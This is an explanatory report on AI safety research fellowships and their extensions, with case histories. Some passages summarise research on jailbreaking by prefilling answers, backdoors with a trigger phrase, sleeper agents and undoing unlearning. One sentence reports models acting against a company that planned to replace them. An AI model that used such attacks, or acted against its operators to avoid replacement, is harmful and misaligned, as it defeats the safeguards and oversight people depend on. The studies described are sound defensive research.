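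The Transformative AI Fund's ability to tell these proposals apart will depend on its evaluators. The LTFF relied largely on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they funded, and its outgoing head doubts that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop a deep understanding of any one area. A full-time team should answer applicants faster, but it may need more outside advice when the case for a grant depends on a technical detail.

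This matters less to MATS fellows than it did in 2024, since the programme now pays for extensions itself. It matters more to fellows from programmes without extensions, and to anyone whose extension ends before they have finished answering a hard question. A MATS fellow in that position may have a better chance with the MATS Residency, which was designed for long projects, than with a fund looking for new projects.

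## How do projects continue at host organisations and in other fellowships?

Fellows can often avoid applying to an outside funder if their mentor wants the project to continue. MATS groups its mentors into "streams", each with its own research agenda, and mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations have shared one of them. According to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, fellows in this stream frequently receive money and mentoring after the main phase to finish their project. This usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, though MATS doesn't give figures for how often either happens.

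Research questions mostly come from the mentors' pitches at the start of the term. Fellows may pitch ideas too, but the researcher who proposed a project is normally its primary mentor, and MATS makes the primary mentor the main decision-maker on key milestones. A fellow who wants to replace a proxy problem with the harder question in month five therefore has to persuade the person who suggested the proxy. That may be easy if the mentor always saw the proxy as a first step.

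The stream has since narrowed. MATS's newer description, *Anthropic*, lists 11 mentors, all of whom work at Anthropic, and omits the earlier reference to pitches from Redwood and OpenAI.

### An extension with the host

MATS also lets fellows spend the extension at approved workplaces outside its offices. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Its MATS fellows work in ARC's office from the start and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Each fellow and their mentor choose a project that suits both ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows work on several projects, so staying on at ARC might mean continuing with ARC's agenda rather than the original project.

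Other MATS mentors vary in how much of a project they decide. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity tests assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. Abram Demski, who studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems, discusses his current research with fellows and tries to settle on a topic by week two.

Programmes rarely say in their advertisements who owns the code and data. Pivotal is an exception. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) promise in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* that fellows keep ownership of their research. Elsewhere, ownership depends on what the fellow signs. People who are not employees normally keep the copyright in what they write unless they sign it away. When Anthropic launched its fellowship in 2025, it specified that fellows would not officially be its employees.

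Owning the code is not much use if it only runs on the host's systems. Anthropic's fellows mostly avoid this problem. In an advertisement for its mid-2026 rounds, Anthropic told applicants they would mainly use external tools, such as open models and models that anyone can pay to use online. Fellows could continue that work elsewhere if somebody paid for the computing.

That could be expensive. MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing in its winter 2027 term, and Anthropic offers about $15,000. Three months at $15,000 a month would cost $45,000, more than the LTFF's average grant of about $38,000, and many of those grants also had to cover living costs. But Pivotal advertised £2,500 or more for a nine-week term, roughly a tenth as much per month. Some of its fellows study policy, though, and may need little computing power.

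The advertisements also don't explain what happens when a host loses interest in a project. How much this harms the fellow probably depends on who pays them. In a MATS or Pivotal extension, the fellowship programme pays, so the fellow should still have an income but may need a new mentor. Mentors also change jobs, and a mentor's new employer may have no use for the old project. At least three of the 11 mentors in the Anthropic stream came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Redwood.

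### Extensions outside MATS

Pivotal's extension is the closest to MATS's. It provides up to six months of money, mentoring and office space for "strong projects". In November 2025, Pivotal wrote that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on an extension. But Harvard's *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*, a careers listing for the same application round, gives 70% as the share among fellows who applied for an extension, so the share of the whole cohort that continued may be lower.

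By April 2026, Häberli and colleagues were reporting that about 90% of extension applications from the latest cohort were accepted. The cohort had around 25 fellows, so Pivotal turned down at most two or three, and the extension is almost a second phase for everyone who wants it. Pivotal has been more cautious with its new biodefence fellowship, where extensions last at most two months.

Anthropic planned six months of full-time work for its first fellows in 2025 and now offers four. It mentioned a "possible extension" for the rounds starting in May and July 2026 without saying how long it would be, and its advertisement for the January 2027 cohort doesn't mention an extension.

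Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. Its *Astra Fellowship* describes a five-month programme, but the calendar for the January 2026 round has a three-month main phase followed by a three-month extension. For the next round, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists a single term from September 2026 to February 2027. The host organisation proposes the projects, and fellows work out the details with their mentors.

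Three other programmes don't advertise an extension, including LASR Labs, where each team submits its paper within the 13-week programme, and PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and ecology into AI safety for about three months. After its 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS listed "more structured post-fellowship support" among the things it needed to improve.

At the third, GovAI, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then choose their own topic with advice from a supervisor, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. GovAI encourages them to discuss what they might do next with its staff and network. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes another track, for work other than traditional research, in which GovAI or a partner such as the UK's AI Security Institute proposes the project.

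| Programme | Main phase | Extension | Share who continue | Who pays for the extension | Stated purpose of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 weeks in 2026, 12 from January 2027 | 6–12 months | About three-quarters | MATS | Relieve the shortage of AI safety researchers |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks in 2026 | Up to 6 months | About 70% in 2025, possibly of applicants; about 90% of applicants in 2026 | Pivotal | Get more talented people working on making AI go well |
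| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | "Possible" in mid-2026 rounds | Not published | Not stated | Study Anthropic's priority questions and produce public work |
| Astra | 3 months in January 2026; about 6 from September | 3 months in the January round | Not published | Constellation | Move people into safety jobs or new organisations |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | None advertised | – | – | Produce a paper and help people into safety jobs |
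| PIBBSS | About 3 months | None advertised | – | – | Apply expertise from other fields to AI safety |
| GovAI | 3 months | None advertised | – | – | Launch or speed up careers in AI governance |

None of these purposes requires a fellow to move on to a harder question.

### A second fellowship

Some people get more time by joining another programme. For example, some former Pivotal fellows went on to Anthropic's fellowship. A MATS fellow who did the same might keep the same mentor, since nine of the 11 mentors in MATS's Anthropic stream are also on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for its mid-2026 rounds.

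The pay would also be higher. Anthropic paid fellows in those rounds $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. MATS will pay $6,400 a month plus housing in winter 2027.

But getting in is much harder than getting an extension. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of applicants, compared with about 80% for the MATS extension. Former fellows presumably do better than the average applicant, but they have to go through project selection again. Unless the mentor proposes a follow-up project, the fellow will probably end up with a second project of similar size.

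### Residencies and jobs

The MATS Residency gives researchers much more say over their research question. According to Larkin, residents pursue their own long-term agenda, with advisers from AI companies and government institutes. They earn between $155,000 and $285,000 a year and have no preset limit on computing costs. Since MATS pays them, a change of priorities at an adviser's company shouldn't end the project.

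However, MATS has room for only 30 residents a year, and the timing can be awkward. Applications for the winter intake closed on 31 October, when the autumn fellows were only halfway through their main phase, and the next window opens in March.

PIBBSS has also advertised two-year posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. Two years is long enough for a hard problem, but the posts suit only researchers working on the mathematics behind understanding neural networks.

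A permanent job gives the researcher the most security, but it does not guarantee that the project continues. By default, the employer owns what its staff produce and can move them to other work when its priorities change. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company full-time. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Neither figure shows how many people kept working on their fellowship project.

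Many fellowship projects probably didn't continue at Anthropic. The company tells applicants that it works as one team on "just a few large-scale research efforts" and values this over "smaller and more specific puzzles". A project chosen to fit a fellowship term is likely to be one of those puzzles. However, a large team can take on questions that a single fellow couldn't answer, and employees may have access to models and computing power that fellows don't.

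Some people who stay eventually choose the research questions themselves. Sara Price, who was in the MATS extension in spring 2024, now leads Anthropic's work on alignment training and mentors MATS fellows. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood during Astra and now runs a team at Redwood and mentors Astra fellows. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean instead helped to found an organisation, the AI Futures Project, after working with Daniel Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that began as a scenario during Astra.

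### Carrying on alongside other work

Even without an extension or a job, a fellow and mentor can keep working together. LASR Labs reports that many former participants have continued with their supervisors, but it doesn't say how many or whether they were paid. Others do safety research as part of a PhD.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the mathematics of how neural networks learn during the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship. He planned to keep collaborating with researchers in that area afterwards and possibly to supervise PhD students in AI safety. This arrangement suits someone with a university salary and a problem that needs little computing power. The collaborators can choose their own questions, and there is no host who could cancel the project. However, a university or employer may have rights to work done under its contract.

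Someone with a full-time job elsewhere and expensive experiments to run is in a much worse position. They might finish a draft in the evenings, but training several models that may or may not learn to deceive would be much harder.

### Whose question is it?

Staying with a host makes most sense when the fellow's harder question is already part of the host's research agenda. For example, the fellow with the lie classifier would fit in well at Anthropic, where Samuel Marks's team wants to detect when language models are lying, including when this is hard to tell from their inputs and outputs. Other mentors in the stream build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. She needs models that have learned to deceive, and a colleague may already have some. An independent grant could pay for six months of her time, but she might spend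 most of it building these models herself.

Critics can point out that she has this advantage only because Anthropic wants her question answered. The company chooses projects that match its priorities, its mentors pitch most of them, and MATS describes the ideal fellow for the stream as "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". Fellows who want to stay have good reason to propose questions that match those priorities, especially if they hope for a job.

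This pull towards the host's agenda seems real, but it doesn't always make research less ambitious. A company preparing for more capable models may push a fellow to move from studying instructed lies to studying learned deception sooner than she would have on her own. The pull is a bigger problem for people whose questions don't suit quick experiments. Mateusz Bagiński, another 2024 PIBBSS fellow, studied what concepts such as agency and alignment mean and what drives minds to achieve goals. Someone with a question like that would struggle to turn it into a project for the Anthropic stream. They would do better with a theorist as mentor, or with a funder willing to pay for the work without a host.

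## Do fellows use the extra months to finish the first paper?

Fellows mostly do use the extra months to finish their first paper, judging by what fellows, mentors and staff have reported. The evidence is thin, though. Hundreds of people have been through an extension, but the only published study, which MATS released in February 2025, covers the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension, known as 5.1.

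### Who answered

MATS surveyed fellows twice. Towards the end of the extension, 16 fellows replied, most of them based at the London office. About five months after the programme, 18 answered a follow-up survey and gave interviews. At most half the cohort replied each time, and the first survey largely missed the 45% who worked remotely. MATS doesn't say how many fellows replied both times. MATS staff also added their own impressions.

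MATS staff wrote the study, and MATS has an interest in the extension looking good. They acknowledge that the samples were small and that the people who replied may not represent everyone, but say the results matched what staff had seen and heard. That is some evidence, since research managers were in regular contact with the fellows and would know who was finishing a paper, but the same observation from an outsider would be stronger. In MATS's favour, the retrospective includes some unflattering results, such as finding no clear case of a fellow who planned to join a leading AI company and did so.

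### From ideas to papers

Nearly all the fellows had joined the MATS extension to continue research that was only just starting to make progress. They described the main phase as a "melting pot of ideas", where they learned how safety researchers think and talk, and started a project. In the extension they finished their experiments and wrote up the results. Most liked the change from exploring to executing. Many said the extension is often the only part of MATS in which fellows produce work that outsiders can read and judge.

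In January 2026, MATS estimated that about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme falls in the extension. A fellow who spends the whole extension on the first project is in effect doing one project of eight or nine months, with a selection round near the start.

MATS reports that equal numbers of fellows felt they had fallen short of, met or exceeded their initial goals. It doesn't describe the goals, so this is hard to interpret. A fellow who wanted a paper at a top conference and ended up with a blog post would fall short. So would one who spent four months trying to train deceptive models and found that they were only confused. The figures don't separate the first fellow, who failed to complete a project, from the second, who failed to expand one.

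No published survey of extension fellows appears to cover whether their research questions became harder or more general. MATS asked about career plans, support and output, but didn't compare each fellow's question before and after the extension. The retrospective can therefore show that fellows finished things, but not how many also moved on to something harder.

### What is 57% a share of?

About 75% of the fellows finished their research and published it in some form. MATS counts conference papers, preprints, blog posts and code as publications.

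For the stricter standard, MATS reports 57% but describes the figure in two ways. According to the summary, 57% of *those who published* had work accepted by a conference, but according to the body, 57% of *the total cohort* published a peer-reviewed paper. The head counts below assume that the percentages apply to all 36 fellows.

| Outcome | If the summary is right | If the body is right |
|---|---|---|
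| Conference or peer-reviewed paper | 43% (about 15 fellows) | 57% (20 or 21) |
| Published only in another form | 32% (about 12) | 18% (6 or 7) |
| Published nothing | 25% (9) | 25% (9) |

MATS doesn't give the head counts needed to tell which is right. It also doesn't separate main conference papers from workshop papers, which are usually easier to get accepted. Some papers may still have been under review when MATS stopped collecting data in early December 2024.

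Even the higher figure is lower than the mentors might have expected. At the end of the main phase, according to Rocket and colleagues, mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get a first-author paper into a top conference. The mentors were judging ability and didn't specify a date, and they also assessed fellows who didn't get an extension. Still, the extension fellows all had a mentor's endorsement, so one would expect them to do at least as well as the rest.

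Some fellows seem to have needed more than four months to finish even the first project. This matters for harder research, because a fellow who needs the whole extension to finish a paper has no time left for anything else. The longer extensions MATS now offers should help.

### The first deadline came after seven weeks

The spring 2024 extension began on 1 April. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had its submission deadline on 22 May, and an ICML interpretability workshop had one a week later. MATS writes that such deadlines tend to be important milestones and shape what fellows focus on.

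A fellow who started on time had just over seven weeks until the NeurIPS deadline. A ten-week main phase leaves about that long for experiments alone, but these seven weeks also had to cover writing the paper. The fellow with the lie classifier could have completed her first paper in that time, but she could hardly have completed a study of learned deception.

After the NeurIPS deadline in May, nine weeks of the extension remained. These were probably the best weeks for trying a harder question, for fellows who had submitted and could set the paper aside for a while. But they were also the last weeks of funding, when many fellows had to look for jobs. A fellow could have ignored the deadline and started on the harder question in April, at the risk of finishing the extension with nothing submitted.

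While the extension was still running, Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS expected fellows to "formalize their research projects into publications" and plan their careers. In the retrospective, MATS says it should keep encouraging publications and concludes that many fellows would benefit from timing their projects around conference deadlines.

One suggestion for future extensions is to fit the scope of projects to deadlines, as well as their timelines. Planning a timeline around a deadline mostly affects when a fellow stops experimenting and starts writing, but fitting the scope to it can mean choosing a smaller question, which is how proxy problems arise in the main phase.

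MATS has a decent argument for deadlines. It found that fellows tend to concentrate on hands-on tasks and could use more help managing their projects. Without a deadline, a fellow can easily spend four months running experiments that nobody else sees. A fellow who tries a harder question also needs to write up what happened, especially if the approach didn't work.

Extensions now last at least six months, so fellows can skip one conference and still submit to another. But a longer extension also includes more deadlines, and a fellow who aims for each one could spend a year on small projects.

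### What employers look for

Fellows have career reasons to want a paper. At the end of the winter 2023–24 main phase, over 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Almost all respondents to the end-of-extension survey hoped to join an existing safety organisation, and most worried about whether they had enough experience. Former fellows told their successors that publishing and a good reputation are valuable for future opportunities.

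Employers may care less about papers than fellows think. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organisations learn far more from working with a candidate, or hearing about them from a trusted colleague, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. The interviewees also felt that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

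An extension gives a fellow time to show that independence. Suppose the fellow with the lie classifier decides for herself to study learned deception and plans the experiments. Her mentor will learn more about her judgement than if she works through a list of extra tests for the first paper, even if the experiments find no deception. This assumes the mentor is still paying attention, which fellows can't take for granted during an extension.

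However, the same interviews give a fellow who needs a job soon a reason to choose a safer project. The technical organisations strongly preferred people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Most expected people who create new research approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. A fellow applying this spring might therefore do best with a solid paper on the mentor's agenda, while one who can wait has more reason to practise choosing research questions. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, so they are a rough guide at best.

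Papers and references are hard to separate because many mentors want a paper from the project. A fellow who abandons a nearly finished paper to pursue a harder question may disappoint the person whose reference matters most.

### Room to explore

Every fellow in the MATS study valued the extra autonomy of the extension. Sara Price liked having more time to explore and found it easier to collaborate with people in other streams because the extension had less structure. MATS quotes her to support its point that fellows produce their most readable work in the extension, but the benefits she describes have little to do with finishing a paper.

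Collaboration across streams could plausibly help a project grow, since two fellows with different skills could attempt a question that neither could answer alone. They could also start an unrelated project. MATS doesn't say how many of these collaborations there were or what came of them.

Another fellow, Roman, told MATS that his research manager had helped him go from "stupid/crackpot ideas to deeper understanding and solid results". That sounds like more than polishing a draft, but the remark is too short to show whether he moved on to a harder question or found a better answer to the same one.

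MATS has continued to present the extension as a time for independent work. It told applicants in January 2026 that it expects extension fellows to work with high autonomy, and its *Summer 2026* page describes them as continuing to develop "independent research". Autonomy allows fellows to take on a harder question but gives them little reason to, so those with a half-finished paper will often choose to finish it.

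Research managers can raise the issue of finishing the first paper. In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes describes being a research manager in London in 2025, mostly with extension fellows. Much of the work helped fellows finish, such as setting weekly goals and reviewing drafts. But Holmes also tried to challenge fellows' plans and conclusions, and sometimes gave feedback on the direction of the research. There can be more room for feedback on direction in the extension than in the main phase.

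Holmes suggests asking whether a research direction is tractable and whether it serves the ultimate goals of AI safety. For the fellow with the lie classifier, tractability favours studying instructed lies, while the goals of AI safety favour studying learned deception. Holmes writes that pushing back takes a conscious effort, and the weekly meetings lasted about half an hour. A fellow who already doubted a proxy problem would have had someone to discuss those doubts with, but a fellow who was happy with the problem might never have had to defend it.

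### What a mentor and a recent fellow say

Neel Nanda writes in a 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, that fellows often take an extension of 3 to 12 months "to finish their paper and sometimes publish a second". Nanda has mentored about 50 junior researchers and leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally. He doesn't say whether the second paper tends to address a harder question.

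Nanda's fellows have a head start on most other fellows. Before the main phase, they do five weeks of online preparation, ending with a two-week research sprint. They then work in pairs for 12 weeks, aiming to write a paper, and Nanda says all recent fellows have published theirs at a top conference. If even these fellows often need more time to finish, the main phase probably isn't long enough for a good paper in many other streams either.

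Boyd Kane, a fellow in the winter 2026 main phase, gives a more detailed account in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), published in May, early in the extension. Kane and a co-author had just submitted a paper to NeurIPS, as had many others from the cohort. Kane planned to move to London, add stronger results to the same paper and then look for a job.

Most of that plan is finishing existing work. The "stronger results" could mean widening the project somewhat, but Kane doesn't go into detail. The job search was also important. Kane thinks the extension lets fellows hold out for a good safety job instead of having to take the first well-paid job making AI more capable. He adds that MATS is happy for people to leave early if they find full-time work. Fellows who spend several weeks on applications and interviews have less time for research of any kind.

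Kane's team was more unusual in how it used the 12 weeks before the extension. It spent about five of them exploring ideas and running small experiments to see which were promising, while most teams, as far as Kane could tell, spent two weeks at most. Its mentors, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, encouraged fellows to look for a question they were excited about and kept pushing them to be faster and more ambitious.

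That left about seven weeks for the project itself. Spending so long on the choice of question would have been risky without an extension, since any setback could have left the fellows with nothing to publish. The extension meant they could expect to have time to finish later. Kane doesn't say that the mentors planned it this way. But the example suggests that an extension could lead to more ambitious research even if fellows use it only to finish their first paper, provided they know early that they are likely to get one and choose their first question accordingly.

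About three-quarters of fellows now continue, so that is a reasonable bet for most of them. But a fellow who spent five weeks exploring would have very little to put in the research plan. Mentors who have seen many fellows go through the selection can judge that risk better than a newcomer can. A fellow whose mentor offers a shortlist of ten-week projects will probably pick one and then spend the extension finishing it.

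## Which extended projects grew, and how?

MATS fellows Aengus Lynch, Phillip Guo and Aidan Ewart had a paper out by the end of February 2024, about a month before that winter's extension began. They could then spend the spring on a harder question. Theirs is the clearest published case of a project broadening its scope in about the length of one extension. Other projects grew over several years, usually with new people or a new organisation.

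It is often hard to tell what an extension contributed, because fellows tend to thank MATS or name their cohort in their papers but rarely say which phase of the fellowship the work comes from. The histories below therefore rely on publication dates, grant records and what the researchers wrote at the time.

### From one forgetful model to three kinds of misbehaviour

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a language model, such as how to make a biological weapon. Training a new model without the text that contains it is expensive, so researchers have devised "unlearning" methods, which further train a finished model to remove the knowledge. But these methods may only suppress it.

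Lynch, Guo and Ewart tested this in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), written with Stephen Casper, a MATS mentor that winter, and one other researcher. They took a model that two other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model seemed to have forgotten them on its creators' tests, but other kinds of questions brought much of the knowledge back. This was a good question for a main phase because the model already existed, its creators shared their test prompts, and anyone can check an answer about Harry Potter.

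According to Longterm Wiki's *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension*, a copy of an LTFF grant record, the fund gave Lynch about $52,000 for six months of projects on "latent adversarial training and persona explainability". The record is dated January 2024, which may only mean the first quarter of the year. Either way, Lynch sought funding for work beyond refining the February paper.

Ordinary adversarial training gives a model inputs designed to make it misbehave and trains it to behave well anyway. Latent adversarial training instead changes the numbers inside the model while it processes a prompt. If a bad behaviour is hidden rather than absent, the right change should make it appear, so that training can correct it. Casper had already worked on a version that pushes the model away from good behaviour in general, and the new version pushes it towards a specific bad behaviour, such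 as giving instructions for a bomb.

By July 2024, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues had tried the new version on three problems, described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The first was jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests. One trick is to write the beginning of the model's answer for it. This worked 49% of the time on a version of Meta's Llama 3 model, 14% after ordinary refusal training, and 7% when the team added latent adversarial training and a related technique. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 64% to 61%.

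The second problem was backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves well until its input contains a secret trigger. In one of the five models tested, the trigger was the phrase "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores being safer. When the trigger was present, the backdoored model's answers averaged −10.1 at first, −4.3 after standard training and +2.5 with latent adversarial training. The training never used the trigger.

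The third problem was again unlearning, now of dangerous biology and hacking knowledge as well as Harry Potter. The team tried to restore the dangerous knowledge by retraining each model on the same two examples up to 20 times. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost performance in models that had used existing unlearning methods and 60% in those that had used the new one. The new method did better, but an attacker with two examples could still undo more than half of the unlearning.

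The project's question changed from whether one model had really forgotten something to whether training can remove several kinds of unwanted behaviour. This widened the project rather than completing it, because the February result would have stood even if the new method had failed on all three problems.

The team oversold one result by suggesting in the introduction that their method solves the "sleeper agent" problem, named after a model that other researchers had trained to turn harmful when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. But they tested only small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they knew roughly what kind of harmful behaviour to look for. Later in the paper, they write more carefully that the results "support but do not yet confirm" that the method removes the mechanism behind the behaviour. Unlearning is also still an open problem. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*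 (2026), which cites both papers, is about forgotten knowledge that leaks out of a model's internal activity.

### How they did it in a few months

The team had other advantages besides time. Its mentor already knew the method. Nearly all of the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, and each training run took less than 12 hours, so a failed run set the team back only a day. The Center for AI Safety provided computing power, and Open Philanthropy provided some of the funding.

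It also had six core contributors, five listed under MATS and one under the Astra Fellowship. Three led the jailbreak experiments, Ewart led the backdoor experiments, and Guo and Cindy Wu handled unlearning. If all six worked full-time from April to July, they put in around 20 person-months, about twice what a LASR Labs team has for a paper. A single fellow with a six-month extension would have had to choose one of the three problems.

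One limit of this case is that much of the growth was in breadth, with people applying one method to three problems side by side. Adding people broadens a project more easily than it deepens it. Our fellow with the lie classifier couldn't divide her harder question among several people as easily, because nobody can test the classifier until someone has a model that really deceives.

Lynch's later research was on a different subject. Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 leading models in fictional companies, let them send emails and read sensitive information, and tested whether they would act against the company when it planned to replace them or changed its goals. Models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases. This research may be more important than the work on unlearning, but it is a new project, so it is better evidence about Lynch's career than about what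 the extension did for the unlearning work.

### What happened to "persona explainability"?

The other half of Lynch's grant is harder to trace. Its most likely result is *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024), which also came out in July. Lynch is the third of seven authors, and most of the traits the paper covers come from a collection of tests of models' personas. But the paper lists affiliations with University College London and two research organisations, not MATS, and no document ties it to the grant.

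A steering vector is a way to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. To make one for flattery, for example, researchers give the model many questions, each with a flattering and an unflattering answer, and record its internal activity for each answer. The vector is the average difference between the activity for flattering answers and the activity for unflattering ones. Adding it to the model's activity should make the model more flattering, and subtracting it should make the model less so.

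Earlier studies had mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions, using 40 question sets and two models, and found variation that the averages had hidden. For several traits, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. Some vectors also worked better when the intended answer was option A, and others when it was option B, even though the team had balanced the options. The vectors usually still worked when the prompt changed, but for some traits they didn't.

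If this half of the grant paid for the persona project, it funded a second project, which tested someone else's method on existing data and could have been done in the main phase. If it paid for something else, that work produced no obvious public output. Funders should probably expect this when they pay one person for two projects, and it's no great loss if the other project does well.

### Steering, from mazes to personas

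Alex Turner, who mentored fellows in MATS's third cohort in winter 2022–23, traces steering vectors back to experiments there on a small network that moved a mouse through mazes to find cheese. The team compared the network's internal activity with and without cheese in the maze, and found that subtracting the difference made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. The same method then worked on language models. Some of the later money paid for finishing existing work, including the LTFF grant for turning blog posts on steering into papers.

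By 2024 researchers were asking whether steering was reliable enough to use, and Tan and colleagues found that it often wasn't. Researchers have since found other uses for the same idea. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that a model trained on wrong answers to maths problems became malicious and sycophantic and started making things up. Steering against those traits after training worked but made the model less intelligent, so the researchers tried using the vectors during training to prevent the traits from forming.

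*The Assistant Axis* (2026), which MATS lists among its fellows' papers, identifies a direction in models' internal activity that predicts when a model is slipping out of the helpful character that chatbots normally play. Models often slipped when talking with emotionally vulnerable users or when pressed to reflect on their own nature. Keeping the activity within a fixed range along that direction made their behaviour more stable, even when people tried to jailbreak them by giving them another persona.

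The research widened on any definition, from getting a mouse in a maze to ignore cheese to keeping a chatbot from encouraging someone in a crisis. But that took three years, and no single extension accounts for it. MATS doesn't deserve all the credit either. A mentor who traces the whole line of research back to one cohort is right about where his own part of it began, but Tan and colleagues credit three separate research groups with introducing steering vectors and related ideas. The later researchers might well have got there without the maze work.

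### Decode Research

Joseph Bloom's project grew into an organisation. He had used an LTFF grant to study decision transformers, models that choose actions much as a language model chooses words. In January 2024 he joined MATS under Neel Nanda and moved to sparse autoencoders, then a promising new tool for seeing what goes on inside language models.

GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied language model, represents each piece of text as 768 numbers at every layer, which are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder translates them into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of which are zero at any one time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise. One of Bloom's features responded to short stretches of text in which someone was thanking or apologising.

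In February 2024, Bloom released *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a set of 12 autoencoders with about 25,000 features each. On average, between 12 and 71 features were active at a time. To check how much information the autoencoders lost, he converted the features back into GPT-2's internal numbers and ran the rest of the model on them. Its prediction error rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. Improvements suggested by Anthropic and others, and the autoencoders' smaller size, had cut the training time from 20 hours to three.

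The release was unpolished. Bloom described his code as "pretty crazy right now", and within a day someone found a bug in one of the techniques. He said the bug made the good results "a-priori quite surprising", but the autoencoders turned out to be fine. A fellow aiming to complete the project would have cleaned up the code, repeated the work on another model and written a paper.

Bloom instead teamed up with Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who ran the website Neuronpedia. Lin had built it as a game in which the public wrote explanations of individual neurons, the basic units of a network. When his short grant was about to run out, he posted the game online in place of the final report his funder had asked for. He and Bloom then dropped the game and rebuilt the site for researchers who use sparse autoencoders. They wrote in their launch announcement, while Bloom was still at MATS, that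 Neuronpedia had a year of LTFF funding and more than 600,000 pages on individual features. Lin worked on it full-time, and Bloom helped set its direction.

The announcement described Neuronpedia as "not an AI safety organization" and said its founders would be more ambitious "if and when it makes sense". But MATS reports that a fellow in its spring 2024 extension co-founded Decode Research, and Bloom names himself as a co-founder. Decode maintains Neuronpedia and SAELens, a popular code library that Bloom wrote for training sparse autoencoders.

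Bloom seems to have stayed close to his first research question during the extension. His July 2024 release on Neuronpedia was about how a general feature of GPT-2 Small splits into more specific ones when the autoencoder gets bigger. He took up harder questions later. In February he had complained that nobody had a good way to measure whether features were interpretable, which made it difficult to know whether a new autoencoder was better than the last. *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, appeared at ICML in 2025, and ML Anthology's *Bloom, Joseph Isaac* lists him and Lin among its many authors.

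Fellows in a different programme took up another of the February questions. Bloom had wanted someone to look for cases where autoencoders mislead, and he later supervised a LASR Labs team that found one, which they called absorption. A feature that seems to respond to every word beginning with a certain letter may skip some of those words because a more specific feature responds to them instead. A researcher who relied on the first feature would miss them. The team did this work during the programme's main phase, without an extension.

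Bloom has since left Decode for the UK AI Security Institute, where he is Head of Model Transparency, but work on the site has continued. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) released the code and four terabytes of data, and Neuronpedia (2026) announced collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The site has also returned to the abandoned idea. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, visitors can now look up 8.6 million neurons in 10 models, with explanations from community researchers.

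I would count the tools as a second project and the benchmark as widening. The tools may still have been the better use of Bloom's time, since many other researchers now use them in their own research. A fellow who builds tools like these during an extension would look unimpressive if judged by papers, and would also fail a strict test of whether the original question got harder.

### A camp project and a grant of $125,000

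AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme in which small teams try out a research project, often alongside a job or a degree. Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in the sixth camp, credits it with getting him into the field. His team won a follow-on grant that he remembers as $125,000, and further grants related to the project followed. For comparison, the camp's organisers later put the cost of a bare-bones edition of the whole programme at $58,000.

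Bushnaq later joined Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and had a group working to understand the models' internals. He has written that this group's agenda "has some relationship with" ideas he developed at the camp. That cautious claim doesn't establish that Apollo took up a harder version of the camp project. The group may have used his ideas without pursuing the project's original question.

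At least five camp alumni have worked at Apollo, including both co-founders. But in MATS's 2024 survey of its own former fellows, one wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Apollo may owe its existence to both programmes, since an organisation can depend on several at once. Anyone who adds up the achievements of different programmes will count Apollo twice.

Another former fellow in that survey was back at Imperial College London, "trying to turn" an idea from the extension of the third cohort into a PhD project. A PhD gives a researcher years to work on one question without reapplying every six months. One respondent had tried living on short-term grants and found it too stressful to continue. That stress doesn't appear in the histories of people who managed to grow a project from grant to grant.

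### Starting with the harder question

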